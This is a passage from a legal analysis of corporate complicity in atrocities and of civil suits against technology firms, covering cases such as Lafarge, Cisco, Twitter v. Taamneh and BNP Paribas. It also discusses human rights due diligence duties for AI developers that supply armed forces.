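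American federal law goes further, and can hold a company guilty of a crime committed by any employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England's failure to report large cash withdrawals, an appeal court also let the jury add together what different employees knew. The judges reasoned that a company could otherwise avoid liability by dividing up its information. Under that approach, the software firm might be treated as knowing something that none of its three employees knew. But later American courts have been reluctant to find a guilty intention by combining what innocent people separately knew.

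The Malabo Protocol, a 2014 treaty that would give an African court power to try companies for atrocity crimes, contains the most explicit rule of this kind. Under Article 46C, a company can have knowledge "even though the relevant information is divided between corporate personnel". The treaty also accepts constructive knowledge, meaning what the company ought to have known. It has not come into force because too few states have ratified it.

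Adding together what a firm's employees know has some appeal, because the firm controls how its departments share information. But it can also be unfair. In a company with 50,000 staff, somebody will have read almost any report about almost any customer, perhaps with no reason to think it concerned the company's work. A better rule would count scattered information only where the company had reason to bring it together and failed to do so. This rule would punish poor organisation rather than knowledge, so legislators should say so openly and set a lower penalty.

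In the Lafarge case, a security committee for Syria met weekly by telephone and kept the company informed through its minutes. The Court of Cassation quoted the minutes of 12 September 2013, which recorded that it was becoming harder to operate without negotiating "directly or indirectly" with networks that international organisations classed as terrorist. Kiefer and Lavite add that Lafont was the direct superior of the deputy who negotiated the payments. The trial judges concluded that Lafont must have known of the payments and approved them.

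AI companies hold similar meetings about risky customers, and the minutes would be among the first documents investigators asked for. They also run software that automatically flags suspicious queries. If no employee reads a warning, it is doubtful that anybody knows its contents, and no court appears to have decided whether the company itself counts as knowing them. But if a manager tells her staff not to look because she suspects what they will find, her instruction would be evidence of wilful blindness.

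### The draft convention on crimes against humanity

States have treaties on genocide and war crimes but none devoted to crimes against humanity. In 2019 the International Law Commission completed draft articles for such a treaty. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2024 to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate the treaty, and a preparatory committee first met in January 2026.

Draft Article 6(8) would require each state, "where appropriate" and subject to its national law, to take measures to make legal persons, including companies, liable for crimes against humanity. The liability could be "criminal, civil or administrative". Germany could therefore keep its system of administrative fines, and a state that thought no measures were appropriate might try to do nothing. The commission took this flexible wording from an earlier treaty on the sale of children, because states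 still disagree about whether a company can commit a crime.

The draft treaty's clause on companies would still go further than the Rome Statute, which leaves companies out. The draft also requires states to criminalise aiding and abetting but omits the Statute's phrase "for the purpose of facilitating", so states could keep the knowledge standard that France applied to Lafarge. Negotiators may change either provision before 2029. The treaty would not cover a supplier whose customer committed only war crimes.

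### The cases compared

The mental states in the last four rows are allegations, except where a court has made a finding.

| Case | What the accused supplied | What the accused knew | Mental standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch and Weinbacher, 1946 | Zyklon B to the SS | That the SS was killing people with it | Knowledge | Convicted and executed |
| Drosihn, 1946 | Technical services for the same firm | Unclear | Knowledge, plus influence over the supply | Acquitted |
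| IG Farben executives, 1948 | Oversight of the company that supplied the gas | Nothing significant about the killings | Knowledge | Acquitted |
| Flick and Steinbrinck, 1947 | Money for the SS | The criminal character of the SS | Knowledge | Convicted |
| Van Anraat, 2005–2009 | A chemical for mustard gas | That Iraq would use the gas, but not proved to have known of genocidal intent | *Dolus eventualis* for war crimes | Convicted of complicity in war crimes, acquitted of complicity in genocide |
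| Kouwenhoven, 2017–2018 | Weapons, trucks, staff and a camp | A considerable chance of war crimes | *Dolus eventualis* | Convicted |
| Lafarge, financing terrorism | Money for three armed groups | That the groups were terrorist organisations | Knowledge | Convicted in April 2026; appeals pending |
| Lafarge, crimes against humanity | The payments to IS | Allegedly, that IS was committing such crimes | Knowledge | Under investigation |
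| Lundin and Schneiter | Alleged requests for military control of an oil area | Allegedly, that this would involve crimes against civilians | Intent, which can include indifference to a known risk | Judgment due on 17 February 2027 |
| Amesys | An interception system for Libya | Allegedly, that it would help the security services to torture opponents | Knowledge | Charged; still under investigation at the last update, in April 2025 |
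| Nexa | Network monitoring equipment for Egypt | Allegedly, that it would help the government to torture opponents and make them disappear | Knowledge | Charged in 2021; charge dropped, according to the company |

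## Can victims sue a technology company for complicity?

Victims of an atrocity can sue a company without waiting for a prosecutor, and they usually need to show only that their account is more likely true than not. For decades American federal courts seemed the best place to sue, because a 1789 law let foreigners bring cases there over violations of international law. The Supreme Court closed that route on 23 June 2026, in a case about surveillance technology that the American company Cisco allegedly built for China. Victims can still use antiterrorism law, ordinary tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and the courts of other countries, but each covers only some cases.

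### The Alien Tort Statute

The Alien Tort Statute gave federal courts the power to hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong that violates international law. The Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) recounts that Congress passed it after two diplomatic embarrassments. Someone had assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and a New York constable had entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. Hardly anyone used the statute until 1980, when an appeals court let foreigners sue another foreigner over torture abroad. Human rights lawyers then filed more such suits, and later began to sue companies.

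In 2004, in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*, the US Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute lets courts hear these cases but does not itself create a right to sue. The Court left judges limited power to recognise new rights to sue, and only if the rule of international law the defendant allegedly broke was clear and widely accepted and the judge considered it prudent to allow the claim.

The justices narrowed the statute further. In 2013 they required suits to have a sufficient connection with the United States, and in 2018 they excluded foreign companies as defendants. In 2021 they held that general corporate decisions made in the United States were not a sufficient connection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor cites research by Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle, who counted only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Companies still had reason to fear the suits, because some defendants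 paid millions of dollars to settle.

### Purpose in New York, knowledge in California

American appeal courts agreed that an accomplice's help must have a substantial effect on the violation. They disagreed about the mental state.

A subsidiary of the Canadian company Talisman Energy held 25% of a consortium that produced oil in Sudan during the civil war. Sudanese victims accused Talisman of helping the government attack civilians and drive them off the oil fields. In *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy, Inc.* (2009), appeal judges in New York held that an accomplice must act with the purpose of facilitating the violation. They reasoned that *Sosa* allowed only rules that nearly every country accepts, and that countries agreed on punishing accomplices who wanted the crime but not those who merely knew about it. Their main modern source was Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute.

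The purpose standard greatly affected the result. Talisman had helped pay for all-weather roads and improved airstrips, knowing that the army might use them for attacks on civilians. The judges reasoned that an oil field needs roads and airstrips. The consortium had also fuelled military aircraft leaving on bombing missions, sometimes at its own expense, but the judges found no evidence that Talisman was involved in the refuelling or that the workers supplied the fuel to help attacks on civilians. A Talisman employee had complained angrily about the refuelling in an email. Senior executives had also protested to the government about its abuses, and the judges counted these protests in the company's favour, although under a knowledge standard they would have been some of the best evidence against it.

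The judges feared that a knowledge standard would let private plaintiffs impose embargoes by suing any company that did business in a repressive country. That worry is fair when a company pays taxes or builds a road, but less persuasive when it fuels a bomber, because that help is much closer to the attack.

In 2011 another appeal court applied the purpose standard to a suit by Kurdish victims of Iraqi mustard gas. The victims sued Alcolac, an American manufacturer of thiodiglycol, the chemical that Frans van Anraat sold to Iraq. Their suit failed because they had not adequately alleged that Alcolac wanted the attacks. Two years earlier, the Dutch Supreme Court had upheld van Anraat's conviction without a finding that he wanted them.

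An appeal court covering Florida and neighbouring states had already accepted that knowledge is enough for complicity. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, did the same in the suit against Cisco.

### What Cisco allegedly built

*Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Berzon and Christen, 2023) gives the fullest judicial account of the allegations. No court has tested them, because judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a suit. Cisco denies wrongdoing and has long said that it did not customise its products for repression.

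In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party began a campaign against Falun Gong, a religious movement with tens of millions of followers. The Party called the campaign a *douzheng*, which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle". Officials wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, that could find believers through their internet use and collect their addresses, finances, contacts and family details. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers did not yet have the technology to build it.

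The plaintiffs allege that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, met President Jiang Zemin repeatedly from 1998 onwards to discuss the project, and that Cisco's trade-show brochures advertised its services as useful for the *douzheng*. In 2001 the Chinese police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design, and the company went on to win several contracts. The complaint describes these contributions:

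- Cisco built a library of "signatures", meaning patterns of online activity typical of Falun Gong believers, and added new ones through regular software upgrades.
- It connected databases so that local, provincial and national officers could all see a believer's profile. The profile followed the person from first identification through interrogation and "treatment".
- It supplied a tool for spotting the picture emails that believers tended to forward, and helped to build a national network of surveillance cameras.
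- Its staff trained police officers and agents of Office 610, the Party body that the plaintiffs say existed to persecute Falun Gong.

Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen brought the suit, two of them on behalf of relatives. One relative had disappeared and the other had been beaten to death in custody. All the plaintiffs say officials identified the victims through the Golden Shield, and nearly all say interrogators used information from it while torturing them into renouncing their faith.

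The plaintiffs cite unusually direct evidence of Cisco's state of mind. An internal presentation allegedly listed the *douzheng* among the system's key purposes, and a Cisco engineer allegedly called it a "major purpose" of the software. In a training session, believers were called "viruses". Shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights risks in seven different years between 2002 and 2010, and consultants regularly sent Cisco summaries of news about the abuses.

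### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Judge Marsha Berzon, who wrote the main opinion, thought these facts would amount to a substantial effect. She compared Cisco's alleged role with that of Emmanuel Rukundo, a Rwandan army chaplain who pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers, and with IBM's alleged supply of computers that apartheid South Africa used to strip black people of citizenship. Unlike Rukundo, Cisco did not pick out individuals, but she did not think this mattered if its system was essential for finding them. She also thought the timing mattered, because China could not yet have built such a system itself. That reasoning would help a vendor whose customer could easily buy the same tool elsewhere.

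Cisco argued that the police could have used the technology lawfully. Berzon replied that they did use it for some legitimate work, but that this did not make Cisco's help less substantial. She cited the appeal judgment against Charles Taylor, where the judges observed that people can use satellite phones to assist crimes and can use weapons lawfully. Cisco also relied on the Perišić case's requirement of specific direction, which Berzon rejected as an outlier.

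Berzon gave two main reasons for not adopting the Rome Statute's "purpose" standard for the mental state. Article 10 of the statute says that the treaty does not limit customary law, and the treaty does not define "purpose". She also disputed the *Talisman* judges' reading of the case of Karl Rasche, a banker who lent money to SS enterprises. In her view, the tribunal acquitted Rasche because a loan was not the right kind of help. The same tribunal convicted another banker, Emil Puhl, for knowingly handling property stolen from concentration camp prisoners. Berzon's position on customary law is the stronger one, since modern tribunals have overwhelmingly required only knowledge. But *Sosa* required near-universal agreement, and a treaty with more than 120 members is hard to set aside as evidence.

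In a footnote, Berzon added that the allegations would probably satisfy the purpose standard too. If Cisco tailored its product to the persecution of Falun Gong in order to win the contracts, the persecution was part of what it was selling. The difference between knowledge and purpose, which matters a great deal for an AI company that sells a standard model, may therefore matter little for one that adapts the model to a customer's criminal aim.

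Judge Morgan Christen called Berzon's analysis careful and said she would join it in an appropriate case. She dissented on the Alien Tort Statute because holding Cisco liable would require an American court to find that Chinese authorities had broken international law. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* noted that the suit had met the Supreme Court's earlier restrictions, because Cisco is American and allegedly did the work in the United States. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in 2024 over the dissent of six judges. In *Doe I v. Cisco Sys., Inc* (2024), judges who supported the refusal wrote that they were not free to depart from *Sosa*, though the Supreme Court was.

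### The Supreme Court closes the door

The Supreme Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, argued that only Congress should create such rights and that these suits inherently affect foreign policy, since even a suit against an American company requires a court to examine what a foreign government did. Since *Sosa*, the justices had said that one sound reason to defer to Congress is enough to stop a court from creating a right to sue, and Barrett thought there would always be such a reason in suits under the statute.

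The justices had agreed to decide whether accomplices could be liable, but their ruling also protects perpetrators. Barrett reasoned that if victims cannot sue a torturer under the statute, they cannot sue the company that helped him. She left in place only the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: violating a promise of safe passage, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. In November 2024, in a suit under the statute, a Virginia jury ordered the defence contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three former Abu Ghraib prisoners, but nobody could start such a suit under it now.

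Sotomayor dissented, joined on this point by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She pointed out that both Congress and successive administrations had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that China had not filed a brief objecting to the suit, though it had filed one in an earlier case. She also cited opinions from the 1790s in which American officials thought the statute covered the abduction of slaves from foreign territory and the plunder of a British colony, neither of which was among the three wrongs that Barrett preserved.

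Sotomayor is more convincing about this case, where the risk to foreign relations seems small, although the US government sided with Cisco. Barrett's general rule fits the Court's other recent decisions about rights to sue. But she gives little reason for keeping the three old wrongs while excluding genocide, beyond saying that she saw no need to revisit those three.

One plaintiff, the American citizen, had also sued Chambers and another executive under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Act allows a claim against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. By eight votes to one, the justices held that it does not cover people who aid and abet torture. Barrett read "subjects" as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, and stressed that the Act never mentions aiding. Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result but not with the suggestion that Congress must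 use particular words. Sotomayor alone disagreed with the result. She thought that an informant who tells a torturer about the victim's weaknesses has subjected the victim to torture. Companies already could not be sued under the Act, which allows claims only against human beings.

The ruling did not settle whether an accomplice needs purpose or only knowledge. Cisco had asked the justices to decide this as well, but the Supreme Court's order of 9 January in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) left that question out. The appeal courts' disagreement therefore remains unresolved, though it no longer matters in practice under this statute. The justices also did not decide whether Cisco's alleged conduct would be complicity under international law. Berzon's opinion is no longer binding, but judges in other countries can still cite her survey of customary law. French judges have used criminal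 law against Amesys and Nexa over broadly similar accusations.

### Recommendation algorithms and terrorism

In 2016 Congress passed a law that expressly allows Americans injured by international terrorism to sue anyone who aided and abetted it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". This applies only if a group that the US government has designated as terrorist committed, planned or authorised the attack.

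The Supreme Court interpreted this law in *Twitter v. Taamneh* in May 2023. A gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017, and IS claimed the attack. American relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew IS used their platforms to recruit and raise money but failed to remove the group, and that their algorithms recommended its posts to people likely to be interested.

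The justices unanimously rejected the suit. They required that an accomplice "consciously and culpably" take part in the wrong to help it succeed, a test the Supreme Court quoted again in the Cisco case. They treated the recommendation algorithms as part of the platforms' general infrastructure because the algorithms matched any kind of content with any user who might like it. The companies had given IS no special treatment and had no known connection with this attack. The justices saw at most a passive failure to stop IS from using a service open to everyone. They did not require a strict link between the help and the attack, but the weaker the link, the more clearly the plaintiffs must show that the help was intentional.

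The ruling gives good protection to the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that one extremist misuses among millions of ordinary customers. The protection may be slightly weaker than Twitter's, because a chatbot composes its answers instead of passing on other people's posts. It would be much weaker for a company that trains a terrorist group's members or adjusts the product for them. The justices left room for liability where a company provides routine services in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

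The law would not help the relatives of people bombed by a national army, because it excludes acts of war and covers only attacks by designated terrorist groups. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in a case that was not about terrorism, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, which allegedly knew that some dealers were supplying traffickers.

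### The verdict against BNP Paribas

American courts can also apply another country's tort law, which is how three Sudanese refugees won a case against the French bank BNP Paribas. The bank had pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions by moving billions of dollars for clients in Sudan and other countries. The refugees argued that its services gave Omar al-Bashir's government access to dollars, which paid for the forces that tortured them and destroyed their homes.

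On 17 October 2025 a New York jury awarded the three plaintiffs more than $20 million. The judge had applied Swiss law because the bank ran much of its Sudanese business from Geneva. Under his reading of that law, an accomplice is liable if it consciously helped and knew or should have known that it was contributing to a wrong. The jury also had to find that the bank's help was a "natural and adequate" cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and that such help tends to produce such harm in the ordinary course of events.

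This standard's mental requirement is easier for victims to prove than *Talisman*'s. A bank that should have known of the crimes can be liable even if it neither knew of them nor wanted them. But the standard is stricter about causation than the international tribunals' test, so a defendant might succeed by arguing that somebody else would have supplied the same help, a defence that is weak before those tribunals.

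The verdict is under appeal. BNP Paribas (2026) stated in August that the trial court had seriously misread Swiss law and ignored evidence that Swiss and European law allowed the transactions. It said that the Swiss and American governments supported its arguments and that it would soon file its reply. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) has joined other organisations in a brief supporting the refugees. American judges will give weight to the Swiss government's view of Swiss law, but they are not bound by it. The bank also disputes that the verdict, even if upheld, would help the more than 20,000 other Sudanese refugees on whose behalf the suit was brought.

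In June 2024, a Florida jury applied Colombian law and ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay $38.3 million to relatives of people killed by a paramilitary group it had financed. Victims of an AI-assisted atrocity could also try suing in the United States under foreign law, but they would need an American court with jurisdiction over the company, a foreign law that covers accomplices, and proof connecting the company's help to their injuries.

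### The suits against Meta

Victims of violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia have sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over algorithms that decide which posts users see. They mainly claim that the company was careless or violated their rights, so they do not have to prove that it was an accomplice to a crime.

In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Meta's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content because such posts kept users engaged. Amnesty drew partly on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. In one internal study from 2016, 64% of people who joined extremist groups on Facebook did so through its recommendations. That study concerned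 Germany, so it shows what the algorithms could do but not how much violence they caused in Myanmar.

Meta accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar. It later said it was appalled by the crimes against the Rohingya, had hired Burmese speakers and had banned the army from its platforms.

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion, claiming negligence and a defective product. Meta argued that they had sued too late. It also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The refugees asked the court to apply Burmese law, which has no such immunity, but a federal judge dismissed the suit before trial. Section 230 would probably protect a developer less if its model wrote the incitement,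 because the law covers only information that somebody else provided.

Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, was murdered outside his home in Ethiopia in November 2021, after Facebook posts identified him and made false accusations against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts and that Facebook did not act in time. He sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want Meta to change its algorithms, hire more moderators and pay more than $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. Meta says that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement and that it invests heavily in removing them.

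Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no power over an American company. The High Court in Nairobi rejected that argument in April 2025, in a case where moderators working in the city had handled content from the region. The judge did not decide whether the algorithms had contributed to the murder, so the claimants will still have to show that Facebook's ranking of the posts, and not just the posts themselves, influenced the killers.

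### Civil and criminal tests compared

| Test | Help required | Mental state | Present use against a technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary criminal law | Substantial effect on the crime | Knowledge | Courts that apply customary law |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | Help that facilitates the crime | Purpose | Prosecution of staff, not the company |
| Alien Tort Statute, *Talisman* | Substantial effect | Purpose | Closed since June 2026 |
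| Alien Tort Statute, Ninth Circuit in Cisco | Substantial effect | Knowledge | Closed since June 2026 |
| US antiterrorism law, *Taamneh* | Substantial assistance through culpable participation | Knowing and conscious | Terrorism by designated groups only |
| Swiss law, as applied to BNP Paribas | Natural and adequate cause of the harm | Conscious help, and knew or should have known of the wrong | Available where Swiss law governs; appeal pending |
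| Negligence, as alleged against Meta | Carelessness that caused the harm | None beyond carelessness | Depends on the country; Section 230 may block it in the United States |

Suppose the relatives of the families bombed on Saturday sue the software firm. The sales manager had heard rumours about earlier bombings but didn't look into them, and she thought another one unlikely. She would not be an accomplice under customary criminal law, and the firm would have won under *Talisman*. But the firm could lose under the Swiss rule, as the New York judge applied it, if a careful manager would have realised what the unit was doing. Under that rule, warning letters such as those campaigners have sent to Microsoft and Google over Gaza could count against a company even if its managers ignored them.

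The relatives would also need the firm's internal messages and server logs to prove their case. American courts can order a company to hand over such records, but a defendant can often avoid producing most of them by getting the suit dismissed early. The Falun Gong plaintiffs sued Cisco in 2011 and lost 15 years later without a trial.

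## What must AI companies do under human rights due diligence rules, and does it protect them?

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should find out whom its customers are harming, try to prevent the harm and, if it can't, consider ending the business relationship. The Principles are voluntary, but a European law will make due diligence compulsory for very large companies from 2029. That law mostly doesn't cover what customers do with a product.

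TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence* explains that human rights due diligence looks for risks a company creates for other people, while the due diligence a buyer does before taking over another firm looks for risks to the company. Human rights due diligence can also protect the company, but only if the company acts on what it finds.

### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

What a company should do depends on how it is connected to the harm. Principle 13 distinguishes three kinds of connection, and the UN commentary published with the Principles explains what a company should do in each case. "Leverage" means the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm.

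| Relation | Example with AI | What the company should do | Remedy for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | A developer secretly trains a model on people's medical records | Stop | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Contributing to harm | A firm tunes a targeting system to find family homes, and an air force bombs them | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains | Provide it or cooperate in it |
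| Being directly linked to harm | A police officer breaks the terms of use of a translation tool by using it while torturing a prisoner | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | Not required, though the company may help |

The line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is blurred. In its guide to interpreting the Principles, the United Nations (2012) gives the example of an internet company that contributes to harm by handing user data to a government, which then uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Principles, later suggested asking how far the company enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to prevent it were. On that view, a firm that is only linked to the bombing of homes in January can be contributing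 to it by June if it has learned of the bombing and done nothing.

Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of involvement in gross abuses "as a legal compliance issue". A company's lawyers should therefore handle it as they handle bribery, and its managers should not weigh it against revenue as they might bad publicity. The UN human rights office gives stronger advice, quoted by the campaign group Access Now, that companies should take this risk as seriously as the risk of taking part in a grave crime, even when their legal liability is uncertain.

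The commentary justifies this partly by the growing number of civil suits over abuses abroad. That reason has weakened in the United States since the Supreme Court's ruling for Cisco. The commentary's other reasons still hold: some countries can prosecute companies for international crimes, and directors and employees can be personally liable.

### One customer, step by step

Suppose an air force at war asks the developer of a general-purpose model for 2,000 accounts "for logistics and intelligence analysis".

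The developer should already have a human rights policy approved by its most senior managers. According to the commentary, financial incentives for staff should be consistent with that policy. A sales manager who earns a commission on an air force contract, with no penalty if the air force bombs families, has a reason not to ask questions.

Before signing, the developer works out who could be harmed. Its staff read UN and press reports about the air force's past strikes, ask which units will receive accounts, and test how often the model mistakes a house for a barracks. They should also consult the people at risk. They will probably be unable to reach families in an enemy city, but the commentary allows them to consult independent experts and human rights groups instead, some of whom may have interviewed survivors of earlier strikes.

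Suppose the staff learn that the air force has bombed family homes before and says each bombing was a mistake. Someone with the authority to refuse the sale then has to decide what to do. She could sell accounts to the supply corps but not to the targeting staff. If she sells to both, she could have the engineers block the model from ranking homes, and insist on a contract that lets the developer inspect records of use and suspend the service.

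The developer then has to track whether these measures work. It might count the queries about homes, the queries it blocked, and the reports of civilian deaths in places that analysts had asked about. In the fifth month, its staff find that analysts used 300 of 40,000 queries to ask what time particular men get home to their families. The question could be innocent, since a careful planner would want to strike while the family is out, but an air force that wanted to kill the families would also ask it. The developer asks for an explanation, and the air force replies that the matter is classified.

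The developer can still put some pressure on the air force by threatening to suspend the service, asking its own government to intervene or agreeing on a common position with the air force's other suppliers. If the air force still refuses to explain, the developer should suspend the targeting staff's accounts, given what it already knows about the earlier bombings. It should also disclose what it can without endangering anyone. If it finds that it contributed to the bombing of homes, it should help to compensate the survivors. Survivors also need a way to complain to the developer in their own language.

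Due diligence is much harder if the model runs on a classified network. Anthropic's chief executive said the company did not know exactly how the US military had used its models in Iran. Under the Principles, a developer should consider this problem before it signs a contract, because it can't track harm it can't see. It could ask the customer to let an auditor with a security clearance inspect the records. If the customer refuses, the developer can expect to have little leverage later.

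### Heightened due diligence in armed conflict

Principle 12's commentary adds that companies should respect the laws of war when they operate in an armed conflict. UN experts have developed this into "heightened" due diligence. Under this standard, a company studies its own product and also the conflict, including who is fighting, what each side has done to civilians and how the company's presence changes the fighting. It repeats the assessment as the war changes and plans in advance how it would leave.

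BSR's *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for Tech Companies* warns that technology companies may worsen conflicts where they operate. BSR is a non-profit consultancy, and its toolkit for these companies, BSR (2022), includes a sample method for sorting countries by risk. This method suits a company deciding where to offer a messaging app. It suits a supplier of targeting software less well, because an army buys such software to fight better, and strengthening one side is bound to affect the conflict. The Principles do not forbid a company from helping an army that fights lawfully, so the useful question for this supplier is whether its product will help the army harm people unlawfully.

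Companies should reassess their risks when courts or investigators issue warnings. In November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, both of whom reject the accusations. Access Now argued, in a statement reproduced in Scoop's *Know Your Customer*, that the warrants put technology suppliers on notice. That is right for due diligence, but a warrant is well short of proof, and a warrant for a leader does not show that a particular company's product helped with a crime.

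A company's duty to leave also depends on its relation to the harm. A company that contributes to an abuse should stop contributing, and under the commentary it may not continue merely because it is trying to persuade the customer. A company that is only linked to the abuse should use its leverage first, and it may consider whether leaving would itself hurt people. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it should accept the legal and financial consequences of the connection.

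The commentary also makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, such as one with a partner that provides an essential product or service for which the company has no reasonable alternative. An AI company would struggle to fit an army into that description, since even a large customer provides money rather than an essential product or service. Even when a relationship is crucial, a company should give the customer less time to change if the abuse is more severe. For the killing of civilians, that should mean days or weeks.

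A company can withdraw some services and keep others. If an air force uses the same cloud account to plan bombing and to dispatch ambulance helicopters, the provider could suspend the first use and continue to support the second. Microsoft did something similar in 2025 when, after a review, it disabled some services for an Israeli military unit. A company that leaves should also keep its records, because survivors and prosecutors may need them and deleting them would look like concealment.

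### How the UN and the OECD apply this to AI

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project explains how the Guiding Principles apply to technology. Since at least 2021, it has worked with a group of technology companies on due diligence over "end-use", meaning what customers do with a product (OHCHR B-Tech, *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)*, 2021). This focus matters because due diligence developed around factories and mines, where the worst abuses usually happen among a company's suppliers, whereas with targeting software they happen among the developer's customers.

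Governments have offered companies some help with due diligence. A 2022 United Nations report on technology companies cites US State Department guidance on stopping foreign governments from misusing surveillance products. Some states also make export credit partly conditional on due diligence, so a company that skips it may find its sale harder to finance.

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the independent experts of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, covers organisations that buy and use AI but do not develop it. Another UN report from the same year addresses developers, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. The Working Group's advice seems to cover a defence contractor that buys a model and builds it into a targeting product. The advice is that such a contractor should map every AI system it uses,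 find out what data the developer trained it on, test it for unexpected failures, and put human oversight in place. The contractor can also use its buying power to demand documents from the developer.

Many businesses now use AI to screen their partners for human rights risks, but the Working Group warns that a company cannot outsource its responsibility in this way. An AI developer could use its own model to read thousands of reports about an air force, but a person would still have to judge what they meant.

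The Working Group says little about war. It wants companies to pay special attention to the severity of harm in conflict-affected areas and states to set specific limits and safeguards there, but it does not explain what those limits should be for a system that selects bombing targets. It is more definite about surveillance, calling for international prohibitions on real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing.

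The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written the most practical guidance for developers. The OECD (2026) approved its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January and published it on 19 February, a date given in Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It covers companies that develop AI as well as those that use it, and has six steps:

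1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it, where appropriate.

The steps are similar to those of the Guiding Principles and are also voluntary. The guidance is still useful for AI companies because it shows how each step relates to the technical risk frameworks they already use. The OECD considers those frameworks weaker on consulting affected people and on remedy. For example, a developer could test its model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities but have no way for a bereaved family to contact it.

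In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, is disappointed that the guidance does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI, but still calls it a useful resource. Countries that follow the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies must run complaints offices, known as National Contact Points. Campaigners can take an AI company to one of these offices, which may mediate and publish its conclusions but cannot order compensation.

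### What European law requires

The European Union made due diligence a legal requirement with *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), then narrowed the law in February 2026 with *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment raised the threshold for EU companies from more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover to more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. A non-EU company is covered if its turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, however many people it employs. Member states must apply the rules from 26 July 2029.

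The largest American cloud companies will almost certainly be covered. The thresholds are based on company size rather than risk, so a small firm that makes only targeting software probably won't be covered, even though its product may be far more dangerous. The Guiding Principles apply to companies of every size.

For a supplier to armies, the more important limit is the definition of the "chain of activities" that a company must check. On the supply side, the chain includes those who design, make or develop parts of the product. On the customer side, it includes only business partners that distribute, transport or store the product for the company. An air force that uses a model to choose targets does none of these things. The European Commission's 2022 proposal mentioned the use of a product, so leaving it out of the directive looks deliberate. The directive also excludes the distribution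 of weapons and other export-controlled products once officials have authorised the export.

Victims' lawyers could also rely on a company's duty to check its own operations, since a developer that answers an air force's queries on its own servers is arguably doing more than selling a product. They could add that the law requires companies, where relevant, to change their "design and distribution practices". But if running a service made everything the customer did with it part of the provider's operations, the narrow definition of the chain would do little to limit software companies' duties. A court seems more likely to accept the argument where the company's own engineers helped to rank the houses.

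Where the directive applies, it is stricter than criminal law about ignorance, because a company must deal with harm that it identified or "should have" identified. The company must also keep its due diligence records for at least five years. If nothing else works and the governing law allows it, the company must suspend the business relationship for the activities concerned, unless suspension would do manifestly more harm. Before the amendment, the directive required companies to end the relationship altogether in some severe cases. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €45 million for a company that turns over €1.5 billion.

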